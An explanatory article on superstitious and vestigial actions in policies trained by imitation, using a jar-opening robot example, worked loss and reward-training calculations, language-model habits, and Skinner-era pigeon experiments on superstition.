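# Superstitious and vestigial behaviors in policies learned by imitation

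## What counts as a superstitious or vestigial behavior in a learned policy

In machine learning, a superstitious behavior is something a trained system does that has never helped with its task. A vestigial behavior once helped but no longer does. Psychologists have used "superstition" in this sense since B. F. Skinner's experiments with pigeons, and biologists call a trait vestigial when it has lost the function it evolved for. Both kinds of behavior can arise when a system learns by copying, because a recording of someone doing a job well also contains much that didn't contribute to the success.

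Suppose a person steers a robot arm by remote control to open two hundred jars while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. She taps each lid twice before gripping it. Engineers then train a neural network on the recordings and let the robot work alone. The robot also taps each lid twice before opening the jar.

### Learning by copying

The person in this example is the demonstrator, often called the expert in the literature, and the network is the robot's policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, which may return one fixed action for each state or a probability for every possible action. Imitation learning means training a policy from a demonstrator's recorded behavior, with no reward for doing the task well. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) notes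 that the aim is to replicate the expert's behavior, which normally doesn't include finding better strategies. By that standard the taps are not a defect, because a robot that left them out would imitate the demonstrator less accurately, even though it would open jars just as well.

Researchers who study animal behavior distinguish imitation, which is copying a demonstrator's actions, from emulation, which is pursuing the same result by any means. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) applies this distinction to machine learning, and the jar robot is clearly imitating.

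The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning, which treats copying as a prediction problem. For every instant of the recordings the network receives the observation *o* and has to give a high probability to the action *a* that the demonstrator took. Training adjusts the policy π to lower this quantity:

L(π) = − average, over all recorded pairs (*o*, *a*), of log π(*a* | *o*)

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same loss in a more general form, with the history of observations and the task instruction as inputs. This loss does not measure whether the jar opened. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a policy to increase a reward, such as one point per opened jar.

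The recordings cover only the situations the demonstrator encountered. Once the robot acts alone, a grip that lands a few millimetres off may leave the lid at an angle that no recording contains. The robot's next movement is then little better than a guess, and its error affects the movement after that. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts alone is called distribution shift (often also "covariate shift"). Because of it, *Physical AI* warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success on the real task.

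### Irrelevant actions and irrelevant cues

Suppose also that a colleague at the next bench kept the same hours as the jar robot's demonstrator. His lamp was on while she worked and off during lunch, when the recording continued but the arm stood still. A network can predict her movements fairly well from that lamp, so the robot may not move at all in a kitchen with no lamp lit.

The taps and the lamp are different kinds of fault, though people often confuse them. The taps are an irrelevant action, meaning an action, or a feature of one, that could be removed without changing how well the robot does the task. The lamp is an irrelevant cue, meaning an input that predicts the demonstrator's action in the data but does not cause it. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) call such inputs nuisance variables and give the example of a cloned driver that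 brakes when the brake light on its own dashboard is lit. A cloned policy shows causal confusion when it relies on such cues instead of the true causes of the demonstrator's actions. In one common form, the copycat problem, the cue is the policy's own previous action, which the policy repeats because demonstrators usually repeated theirs.

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) puts the requirement on a good policy into one line. Let *u* stand for the features that really caused the demonstrator's choice, such as the position of the jar, and *v* for a shortcut feature, such as the lamp. An ideal policy then satisfies

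P(*a* | *u*, *v*) = P(*a* | *u*)

In words, once the position of the jar is fixed, switching the lamp on or off should not alter the probability of any movement.

The recordings alone may not be enough to tell which inputs belong under *u* and which under *v*, since lamp and movement went together all day. To find out, someone has to intervene by setting the cue by hand, with all else unchanged, and watching what depends on it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use the notation do(·) to distinguish intervening from observing. P(move | lamp on) is high because it describes the moments when the lamp happened to be on during the recordings. P(move | do(lamp on)) describes what the demonstrator does when somebody else switches the lamp on, at lunchtime for example, and it is no higher than P(move | do(lamp off)). De Haan and colleagues propose the same check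 for the brake light. Repeating the intervention on the robot shows whether the clone relies on the lamp.

A policy can have either fault without the other. The jar robot may tap each lid because there is a closed lid in front of it, just as the demonstrator did. In that case it has cloned the demonstrator accurately and misread no cue. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports a similar case in real robots. The team trained four policies to move blocks with two arms, each on 100 demonstrations, and replaced 0, 20, 50 or 80 percent of these with trajectories that contained pauses and detours. Between the cleanest and the most contaminated set, the demonstrators' average wrist path grew by 0.215 metres and the policies' by 0.194 metres. The robots kept about 90 percent of the added distance but only about 45 percent of the jerkiness.

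In the reverse case, the movement is useful but the robot makes it on the wrong occasions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out vertically or horizontally depending on whether another book lay on top. Both motions were equally common in the training data, but each occurred more often with one background color. In tests against the white background that went with horizontal pulls, the robot often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and that book fell. The robot succeeded in 44 percent of trials, rising to 84 percent after the researchers traced the failures to particular demonstrations and rebalanced the data.

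The remedies therefore differ. Recording some sessions with the lamp off would weaken the lamp's link with movement, but the taps would persist unless the demonstrator stopped tapping, which would not affect that link. There is some dispute about whether causal confusion deserves its own name or is just covariate shift driven by feedback, but the intervention on the lamp has the same result either way. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports the disagreement and concludes that under either name the family is "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

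### Superstition, vestige, error and hidden use

The demonstrator may tap because she once tapped a lid by chance and the jar opened easily. Her taps are then superstitious, meaning an irrelevant action acquired through a coincidental or confounded link with success. Or she may have learned on old jars whose lids stuck, where a tap or two did loosen them, and kept tapping on new jars whose lids never stick. In that case the taps are vestigial, meaning an irrelevant action that persists after losing its function.

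The two robots cloned from these two histories could move identically, so no test of their present behavior would tell them apart. That requires knowing where the behavior came from, and the relevant history may be the demonstrator's rather than the robot's. Detours in robot data are a fairly clear case of vestigial behavior when they arise in the way *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes. An operator who watches the arm through delayed video overshoots, waits for the picture to catch up, and corrects. The wait is useful to her, but a policy that copies it has no delayed video to wait for.

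A superstitious or vestigial behavior differs from an error because it doesn't make the result worse. If a robot grips the lid off-center and drops the jar, the grip caused the failure, whereas the taps leave the result unchanged. Actions that are rarely useful, or whose use is hidden, are harder to tell apart from idle ones. If one lid in fifty still sticks, the taps are useful on that jar. An action that only gathers information will also seem idle to an onlooker, because it has no effect on the object.

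### The counterfactual test

A definition that turns on what would happen without the action invites a calculation. Let *f* be the feature in question and *S* a stated set of situations, including how often each occurs. The contribution of *f* is

Δ(*f*, *S*) = P(success | do(*f* kept), *S*) − P(success | do(*f* removed), *S*)

A value of zero means *f* is irrelevant over *S*, a positive value means it helps, and a negative value means it does harm, as the off-center grip does.

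Whether an action counts as superstitious or vestigial depends on *f* and *S*, not on the action alone. Suppose that 2 percent of lids stick, and that the robot opens 90 percent of stuck lids with the taps, 50 percent without them, and all other lids either way. Then Δ is 0 over the lids that do not stick, 0.4 over stuck lids, and 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 over the whole mixture, which is less than one percentage point. An engineer who ran thirty trials on jars drawn at random would have about a 55 percent chance (0.98 to the power of 30) of seeing no stuck lids, and could easily conclude that the taps are useless.

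*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* contains a real example of a motion that looks idle but has a large Δ. A robot had to pick up a block with the nearer hand, but the block was outside its initial view. Policies trained on demonstrations in which the operator reached straight for the block chose the correct arm in 50 to 53 percent of trials, which is chance. Policies trained on demonstrations that included leaning over to look first chose correctly in 100 percent of trials. Each condition had 30 trials. If the block had been visible from the start, the lean would presumably have only added time.

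Whether an action is useless also depends on how success is defined. In the block-moving experiment, the most contaminated policy took 32.6 seconds from first motion to final release, compared with 25.3 seconds for the clean one. The detours may well count as irrelevant if success means only that the blocks arrive, but Δ turns negative if success includes speed. A claim that an action is useless should therefore specify both the measure of success and the set of situations.

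If an engineer cuts the taps out of the jar robot's motion, the network may have to open a lid it hasn't tapped, which no recording shows, and it may fumble. Δ would then be positive even though the taps do nothing to the lid. One way to avoid this problem is to compare the robot with a second policy that learned from demonstrations without taps. Maniformer used this method to compare leaning with reaching straight away. However, two separately trained policies may differ in other respects too.

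### Language models and habits from other sources

The same vocabulary applies to language models, because they are first trained by imitation. They learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in human text. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that this objective is equivalent to behavioral cloning with the logarithmic loss given above, where the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) also treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavioral cloning.

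After imitation, developers usually train the model with rewards, so a habit may come partly or entirely from that later stage. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the origin of one habit, the word "wait" that many models write before they reconsider a step. Among 18 runs of reward training that started from models without the word, only one produced it at an appreciable rate, although accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points. Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, another form of imitation, introduced the word in 13 of 14 models. Reward training could still amplify the habit once it was present. In OLMo-3, an open model, the rate rose from about 5 to nearly 13 occurrences per thousand tokens. The word's origin does not establish whether it is useful to the model.

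Chance outcomes can also bias a model's choices when there is no demonstrator. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave language models a log of two tools, one clearly more reliable, and a scripted run in which the better tool had failed by bad luck. Each model wrote a lesson from that run, and then a fresh session of the same model saw the full log and chose a tool for the next run. Sessions given the lesson picked the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for sessions given an irrelevant note instead. This is close to superstition in Skinner's sense, but the effect was much larger when the log did not state that failures were independent, and in that case a recent failure might reasonably be taken as a sign of a fault.

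### How often, and out of what

Any claim about how common such behaviors are needs a denominator, because the same behavior can produce several correct figures. Suppose engineers clone five jar-opening policies from five people, only one of whom taps. If the policy cloned from that person opens a jar in forty movements, two of which are taps, then taps make up 5 percent of its actions. They occur in 100 percent of its episodes (attempts at the task) and in 20 percent of the policies. A researcher who instead listed the rules the policy seems to follow, such as reach, tap, grip and twist, could report that one inferred rule in four is idle.

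Published figures differ in the same way.

| Source | Figure | What it is a share or rate of |
|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* | about 90% | extra wrist path in the demonstrations that the policy kept |
| *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* | 44% | test episodes that succeeded, all with the misleading background |
| Kou and colleagues | 1 of 18 | reward-training runs, from models without "wait", that produced it |
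| Nakayashiki | 11.6% | next runs in which a model with the lesson chose the worse tool, after a chance failure of the better one |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, and even one study's result can look different depending on the denominator. Nakayashiki's 11.6 percent is a mean over 11 models. Six carried the chance failure into the next decision, some strongly, while the effect in the other five stayed below a preset bound of ten percentage points. The figure also applies only after an unlucky failure that the experimenter scripted. Converting it to a rate for agents at work would require knowing how often good tools fail by chance in practice, which the study does not estimate.

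## Why training keeps actions that do nothing

Cloning teaches the jar robot to tap as often as the demonstrator did, and discarding the recordings of failed attempts does not reduce the tapping. Rewarding the robot for opening jars eliminates the taps only if tapping also lowers the reward, and even then a strong habit fades slowly. A short calculation shows why in each case.

### The cloning loss has no term for usefulness

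Divide each action into two parts. Let *u* be the part that opens the jar, such as where to grip and how hard to twist, and let *v* be 1 if the robot taps the lid and 0 if it does not. (In the previous section these letters stood for features of the observation. Here both are parts of the action.) The chain rule of probability gives

π(*u*, *v* | *o*) = π(*u* | *o*) · π(*v* | *o*, *u*)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the cloning loss becomes

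L(π) = − average of log π(*u* | *o*) − average of log π(*v* | *o*, *u*)

The first term measures how well the policy predicts the grip and twist, and the second measures how well it predicts the taps. Neither term depends on whether the jar opened. The second term has the same form and weight whether the taps are essential or do nothing.

Suppose the demonstrators tap in 70 percent of episodes and nothing in the observation indicates which. For a policy that taps with probability *p*, the second term is

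L_v(*p*) = − 0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*)

The loss is lowest at *p* = 0.7, so the ideal clone taps in 70 percent of episodes. The loss there is 0.61 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 for a policy that taps half the time and 3.23 for one that taps 1 percent of the time. It grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so a robot that has dropped the useless taps is a very poor clone by this measure.

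Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, derive the same rule from action counts. The cloned policy they analyze chooses each action in a state as often as the data did, so if 140 of 200 jars were tapped, it taps with probability 0.7. They note that cloning "simply mimics the data distribution" even in states where many actions are about equally good. The theory in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* also covers poor demonstrators, because it allows any policy as the target.

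The figure of 70 percent depends on the logarithmic loss. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, lists several alternatives, including squared error. If *v* is the depth of a downward fingertip movement, squared error is lowest when the policy predicts the average depth, so the robot moves its fingertip 70 percent as far down as in a tap and may never reach the lid. A loss that counts wrong predictions is lowest for a policy that always taps, since that policy is wrong in only 30 percent of episodes. A clone trained with logarithmic loss also taps in every episode if engineers set it to always take its most probable action.

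Habits can also pass from one trained network to another. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish imitation, where the learner receives only the action the expert chose, from knowledge distillation, where it receives the teacher network's full set of probabilities. A robot trained by distillation would receive the 70 percent probability with every example instead of having to estimate it from many jars.

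### Keeping only the successful recordings

Discarding failures and cloning the rest can still preserve useless actions. Developers of language models routinely train this way, sampling many answers and training only on the correct ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) names STaR and ReST as methods of this kind and shows that the training minimizes a cross-entropy loss against the distribution of rewarded outputs, so the model learns whatever those outputs contain.

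Bayes's rule gives the effect on the taps:

P(tap | success) = P(tap) · P(success | tap) / P(success)

If tapping is independent of success, the last two probabilities are equal and cancel, so tapping appears in 70 percent of the successful recordings, the same share as in all the recordings.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a more general result. He defines the action-influence of a state as the variance in the chance of success across the actions the policy might take there, divided by the square of the average chance. At every state, this number equals both the relative improvement from filtering and the amount by which filtering changes the policy, measured by the χ² divergence. If the choice of action has no influence on success, filtering therefore leaves the policy unchanged. In his example, a policy chooses equally often between two options that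 succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. Filtering raises the share of the better option only from 50 to 50.5 percent, and overall success from 50 to 50.005 percent. Russo regards this as excessive caution about useful actions.

Independence is a strong condition, though, and it fails when people who tap more often are also better at opening jars. Suppose half the demonstrators are skilled, and they tap in 80 percent of their attempts and succeed in 90 percent. The others tap in 20 percent and succeed in 30 percent. Within each group, tapping does not affect success. With 100 attempts from each group, the expected counts are as follows.

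| Demonstrator | Tapped | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | yes | 80 | 72 |
| Skilled | no | 20 | 18 |
| Unskilled | yes | 20 | 6 |
| Unskilled | no | 80 | 24 |

Taps occur in 100 of the 200 attempts and in 78 of the 120 successes, so keeping only the successes raises the share with taps from 50 to 65 percent. Tapped jars opened 78 percent of the time and untapped jars 42 percent, so anyone who compared the recordings could easily conclude that tapping works.

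The filtering improves the robot, but it also makes the taps more common. Skilled demonstrators produced 90 of the 120 successes, so a clone that copies grips in that proportion opens 75 percent of jars, up from 60 percent before filtering.

Filtering can even make useless taps useful. Russo notes that when recordings come from a mixture of policies, the clone may need the whole history of the episode. Suppose the clone has that history, that skill lies entirely in the grip, and that nothing before the tap shows who is at the controls. Among the successes, 72 of the 78 tapped jars had a skilled grip, as did 18 of the 42 untapped ones. After tapping, the clone therefore grips skillfully 92 percent of the time and opens 85 percent of jars, compared with 43 and 56 percent when it doesn't tap. Blocking the taps would lower performance, and the previous section's counterfactual test would give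 a positive Δ, even though the taps affect only the clone's own next movement, much as in the copycat problem.

Filtering also leaves fewer recordings to learn from. Kumar and colleagues show that when the recordings already come from an expert, this loss makes the performance guarantee for cloning strictly worse. Proportions in a small set also vary more by chance. Among 20 successful recordings from people who tap 70 percent of the time, the share with taps will typically be about ten percentage points above or below 70, and the clone will copy that share.

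### Reward without a cost

Reinforcement learning would seem more promising, because the reward does depend on whether the jar opens. Write the probability of tapping as *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The number *z*, called the logit, is what training adjusts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the expected update for a policy that chooses between two kinds of output. Applied to the taps, it is proportional to

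*p*(1 − *p*) · (average reward with taps − average reward without taps)

The bracket is zero for taps that neither help nor hurt, so on average reward training doesn't strengthen or weaken them. Rad and colleagues find the same neutral state when an automatic checker accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, because reward then carries no information about correctness.

Training on reward and training on filtered successes have the same effect here because the two methods are closely related. Russo proves that one small step of cloning on a policy's own newly sampled successes points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, and differs only in length.

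The habit drifts even though the average update is zero, because each update uses a finite batch. Suppose the robot tries eight jars and taps four of them. Three of the tapped jars open, and two of the untapped ones do. The difference is luck, but the update makes taps more likely. The next batch may or may not reverse this, and over many batches the logit wanders. This is superstition in nearly the original sense. The steps are largest when *p* is near one half and shrink as it approaches 0 or 1, so once *p* has drifted close to 1, it tends to stay there for a long time.

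In practice the wandering may tend to favor common habits over rare ones. PPO, a common reward-training algorithm, limits how far one round of updates can usefully raise an action's probability, often to about 1.2 times the old value. An action at 50 percent can then rise to 60 percent, while one at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent. Some researchers argue that this limit favored answers that were already likely, and that this explains why certain language models improved at mathematics even when their rewards were random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews that explanation and reports conflicting findings on whether the limit has this effect.

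### A small cost

Now let each tapped jar lose a small amount *c* of reward, perhaps because the taps take time. The bracket becomes −*c*, and the downward pressure on the logit is

*c* · *p*(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.5, *cp*(1 − *p*) is 0.25*c*. At *p* = 0.99 it is 0.0099*c*, about 25 times weaker, because reward training learns by comparison and a robot that taps 99 jars in 100 rarely leaves one untapped to compare with. With a fixed step size, reducing the habit from 99 to 90 percent takes about seven times as long as reducing it from 90 to 50. If the robot always taps, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and no value of *c*, however large, has any effect. Rad and colleagues describe the same barrier for correct answers that a model never produces.

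Drift can also outweigh a small penalty for tapping. Suppose *p* = 0.5, the success rate is 60 percent, each batch has 64 jars, and the penalty is 0.01, where an open jar is worth 1. The push from the penalty is 0.0025 per update, while the typical random push is 0.031, about twelve times larger. The penalty always pushes the same way and the random pushes partly cancel, so their accumulated effects become about equal in size after 150 updates. In a shorter run, tapping could well increase despite the penalty.

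GRPO, an algorithm now common for language models, changes these numbers. It samples a group of attempts at one task, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every jar in the group opens, the rewards differ only because of the taps, so *c*, the reward lost by tapping, cancels out and its size no longer affects the update. For very large groups, the pressure against tapping at *p* = 0.99 is only five times weaker than at 0.5. For groups of eight it is still about 18 times weaker, because 92 percent of the groups contain only tapped jars and produce no update.

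Cloning fresh demonstrations pushes the logit in proportion to *q* − *p*, where *q* is the rate at which the demonstrators tap. If the new recordings contain no taps, *q* is 0 and the push at *p* = 0.99 is −0.99, which is 100 times the push from a cost as large as the whole value of an open jar. The firmest habits therefore start to fall fastest. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove a version of this for a model that mixes an old behavior with a new one. Training by imitation on new data alone drives the weight of the old behavior to zero, even when the model already represents both perfectly. If a fraction λ of the training data still shows the old behavior, the weight settles at λ. They study this as unwanted forgetting, but the same effect removes idle taps, provided the old recordings stay out of the new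 training set.

### A penalty for departing from the clone

Developers often add a term that keeps the rewarded policy close to the one they started from. They subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this penalty is

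π*(*a*) ∝ π₀(*a*) · exp(*r*(*a*)/β)

where π₀ is the original policy and *r* the reward. They read π₀ as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that revises it. An idle action with no cost supplies no evidence, so its probability stays where cloning left it.

With a cost *c*, tapping and not tapping differ in reward by *c*, and the logit settles at

*z* = *z*₀ − *c*/β

If the clone taps 90 percent of the time and *c* and β are both 0.1, the logit falls from 2.20 to 1.20 and the robot ends up tapping about 77 percent of the time. Training converges there, so running it longer does not help. *c* would have to be 2.2 times β to bring tapping down to 50 percent, and 6.8 times β to bring it down to 1 percent. If *c* equals β, a robot that began at 99 percent would still tap 97 percent of the time.

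The penalty stops the drift by pulling the logit back toward *z*₀, so the habit becomes permanent instead of unpredictable. Robot training can follow a similar sequence of cloning and reward. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model, a large robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It first trains the model on demonstrations with the logarithmic loss, then keeps that clone frozen as the reference while PPO trains on reward.

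### Where the assumptions fail

These results assume that training can adjust the taps and the grip separately, that the network has enough capacity to represent both, and that nothing in the data or the reward penalizes tapping except where *c* appears. None of these assumptions holds exactly in real training.

The claim that reward leaves idle actions alone depends most on the assumption that training adjusts tapping and opening separately. Suppose instead that the policy chooses among three complete outcomes using a single set of probabilities. It taps and opens the jar (50 percent), opens it without tapping (20 percent), or fails (30 percent). Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the push on each outcome is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Both ways of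 opening the jar have an advantage of 0.3, so the push is 0.15 with taps and 0.06 without. By the time failures have fallen to 1 percent, the paper's equations give 90 percent tapped openings and 9 percent untapped ones. The tapped share of openings has risen from 71 to 91 percent without any luck or difference in reward. With separate logits, it would have stayed at 71 percent. Rad and colleagues likewise find that, among equally good answers, the one that starts out most common takes over.

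A real network falls between these cases because it usually chooses actions one after another but shares its weights among them. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) study this sharing in language models in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They define a strategy as a group of answers that training updates strengthen or weaken together. They prove, under conditions on step size and answer length, that GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate nearly all the probability for a question on one strategy. A useless habit that shares its updates with the winning strategy would become more common along with it, and a habit tied to a losing strategy would disappear even if it was useful. In their experiments, a fixed KL penalty did not reliably prevent this concentration. Their theorem about the penalty, however, assumes a large gap in reward between the best strategy and the next, which does not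 exist between tapped and untapped jars.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* calls the assumption about capacity realizability, meaning that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy. A network that is too small has to leave something out, and the loss doesn't give more weight to the actions that matter. For example, a network might be able to learn only one of two things: to recognize the one lid in a hundred that must turn the other way, or to tap at the right rate. Recognizing the lids lowers the loss by 0.056 per jar, while moving the tap rate from 50 to 70 percent lowers it by 0.082. Training therefore favors the network that taps correctly, even though it fails on every reversed lid.

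Training can also discourage extra actions without an explicit penalty. Many reinforcement-learning methods discount later rewards, for example by 1 percent per time step. Two extra movements then reduce the value of an open jar by about 2 percent, which has the same effect as a penalty of 0.02. Time limits work similarly. The block-moving robots of the previous section took about seven seconds longer after they had copied detours, enough to turn some successes into failures under a tight deadline. Keeping only the fastest recordings would also reduce taps, because selection would no longer be independent of tapping. When neither reward nor selection depends on length, nothing discourages extra actions in this way, which is relevant to the useless reasoning that reward training can leave in language models.

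### The case for copying everything

Someone who knows that the taps do nothing can leave them out, but a learner with only recordings can't easily distinguish them from a step whose effect is hidden, such as a slight backward turn that seats the thread before the lid goes on. If exactly one step in ten is necessary and the learner doesn't know which, dropping a step at random ruins the job one time in ten and otherwise saves a moment. Whether dropping it is worthwhile depends on how bad a ruined job is compared with the value of the time saved, which the later section on evolution expresses as an inequality.

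A learner has to run trials to find out which steps of a procedure are necessary. De Haan and colleagues note that if each of *n* inputs may or may not have caused the demonstrator's action, there are 2^*n* possible sets of causes. Likewise, a ten-step procedure has 1,024 possible sets of necessary steps. A learner can rule out many of these at once, but it has to risk some failed attempts to do so.

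Kumar and colleagues give a formal argument for copying. They prove that when the demonstrator is flawless and nothing else is assumed about the task, every method of learning from the recordings has a worst-case shortfall of at least the order of |S|*H*/*N*, where |S| is the number of possible situations, *H* is the effective length of the task and *N* is the amount of data. Cloning matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Its shortfall comes entirely from situations missing from the recordings, so knowing which recorded actions were idle would not reduce it.

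The argument weakens when the learner has reward information and the task has few critical moments. Near the start of a reach, for example, many movements lead to a good grasp. A learner with rewards can settle on any of them, while a clone reproduces the demonstrator's particular mixture. On a simulated task of opening a drawer and grasping an object, Kumar and colleagues found that cloning scripted expert recordings succeeded 33 percent of the time. A carefully tuned method that also used rewards reached 52 percent on the same recordings, and 92 percent on an equal amount of data from a noisier version of the expert, which included failed attempts. The reward-based method did not have this advantage on every task. On human demonstrations of opening a door, it scored 79 percent and cloning scored 86, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in each score.

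## Experiments on superstition and copying in pigeons and people

A policy trained on reward can learn a useless habit if reward follows it a few times by chance. Psychologists proposed a similar explanation for superstition in animals in the 1940s, but later experiments with pigeons have mostly contradicted it. There is stronger evidence that people copy useless actions, although researchers still disagree about why.

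### Food on a timer

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner (1948) described what hungry birds do when food arrives regardless of their behavior. He kept eight pigeons at 75 percent of their normal weight and put each in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, usually every 15 seconds.

Six of the eight birds developed a movement so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting it. One turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and the sixth made pecking or brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. A bird typically repeated its movement five or six times in 15 seconds.

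Skinner explained these habits by accidental reinforcement. A bird becomes slightly more likely to repeat whatever it was doing when food arrived. If the next feeding comes soon enough, the bird may well be doing the same thing again, and the food strengthens the habit further. Repetitions that bring no food weaken it, so long intervals between feedings are less likely to produce a habit. He compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to a bowler who twists his arm after the ball has left his hand.

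This process resembles the drift described in the previous section. A bird that turns often will often be turning when the food arrives, even though turning does not make it arrive. Since early coincidences determine which movement becomes a habit, different birds should develop different habits, and Skinner reported that they did.

Skinner also had suggestive evidence from one bird that hopped from its right foot to its left. When he stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit nearly died out, and the hopping returned when feeding resumed. After he stopped and restarted the food again, the bird walked around the cage instead and never went back to hopping. Chance could easily produce such a switch, but Skinner reported it in only one bird. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*,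 point out that the record of this bird's steps is the only quantitative data in Skinner's paper.

### Behavior between feedings

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure but tracked behavior in much more detail. An observer pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behavior as they occurred, which gave the probability of each in every second after a feeding. Four pigeons received food regardless of what they did, every 12 seconds in some sessions and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in others.

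Staddon and Simmelhag sorted the birds' behavior into two classes. Interim activities, such as circling, flapping the wings, pecking the floor or moving along the wall, occurred soon after a bird ate. Later in the interval, each bird settled into a single terminal response, which usually continued until the food came. When feedings were 12 seconds apart, the terminal response began 6 to 8 seconds after the previous one. Circling was one of the habits on Skinner's list, but interim activities rarely coincided with food, so accidental reinforcement doesn't easily explain them.

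The terminal response was an even bigger problem for his account. In their first sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the food opening than on anything else, and this was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened this behavior. Instead, the birds abruptly stopped doing it and began pecking the wall around the opening. One inexperienced bird made the change between its seventh and eighth sessions, although it had never pecked the wall before and so pecking had never coincided with food.

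Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that pigeons peck because pecking is how they eat, and that the time since the last feeding had become a signal for food, much as a bell can make a dog salivate. They conceded that this didn't explain every terminal response. *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* (Steele, 2019) summarizes their evolutionary explanation for the interim activities, which is that a wild animal has needs besides food, and the moment when food is least likely is a good time to attend to them.

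### The same movements in every bird

*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) reported nine further experiments. In most of them, four pigeons received food every 15 seconds. The pigeons seldom pecked the wall, and they behaved very much like one another. After eating, a bird typically circled away from the hopper and came back. It then stepped from side to side along the hopper wall, bobbed its head, bumped the wall with its breast and scratched at it with its feet. In the first experiment, this wall-directed behavior appeared within two sessions.

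Four of the experiments tested whether consequences, accidental or deliberate, determined what the birds did.

| Change to the procedure | Expected if consequences select the movement | What the birds did |
|---|---|---|
| Two birds learned to peck and two to turn for food before free feeding began | The learned movement often coincides with food and persists | It declined rapidly, and the usual wall-directed movements replaced it |
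| Food stopped for 12 sessions and then resumed | New habits, as in Skinner's hopping bird | The usual movements returned |
| Staying near the hopper brought food | More time near the hopper | No consistent increase |
| Staying near the hopper prevented food | Little or no wall-directed behavior | All four birds began it; one soon stopped, two did it less over time and one continued |

In the last experiment, Timberlake and Lucas moved the hopper to the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds then walked around it with their heads toward the ground, as pigeons do when they search for scattered seed. They concluded that Skinner's explanation was wrong, and that frequent food triggers foraging movements pigeons already have.

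How uniform the birds seem depends partly on how broadly an observer defines a behavior. "Wall-directed" covers stepping, bobbing, bumping and scratching, and Timberlake and Lucas acknowledge that some birds scratched more while others swung their necks more. Chance could still have shaped these individual styles, but the general form of the behavior seems to depend on the species. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which doves on a similar feeding schedule behaved much like pigeons, while chickens scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild relatives do when foraging.

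### Whether pigeons can tell what they caused

If pigeons are superstitious in Skinner's sense, they might be unable to tell food they have earned from food that simply arrives. In 1978, the psychologist Peter Killeen tested a version of this question by asking whether pigeons could tell if they had caused a light to go out. His pigeons pecked a lit key, which went dark sometimes because of a peck and sometimes by itself. Two side keys then lit up. The correct choice was the right key if the bird had caused the change and the left key if it hadn't.

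Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe report in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* that Killeen's pigeons answered correctly in 80 to 90 percent of trials. The birds favored whichever answer earned more food, and they were more likely to answer that they had caused the change if they had pecked very recently. Killeen concluded that animals may act superstitiously because of a bias, even when they can tell whether they caused an event. Such a bias can be sensible, because missing a meal by failing to peck is worse than wasting a peck on food that would have come anyway. The previous section's case for copying every step rests on the same trade-off.

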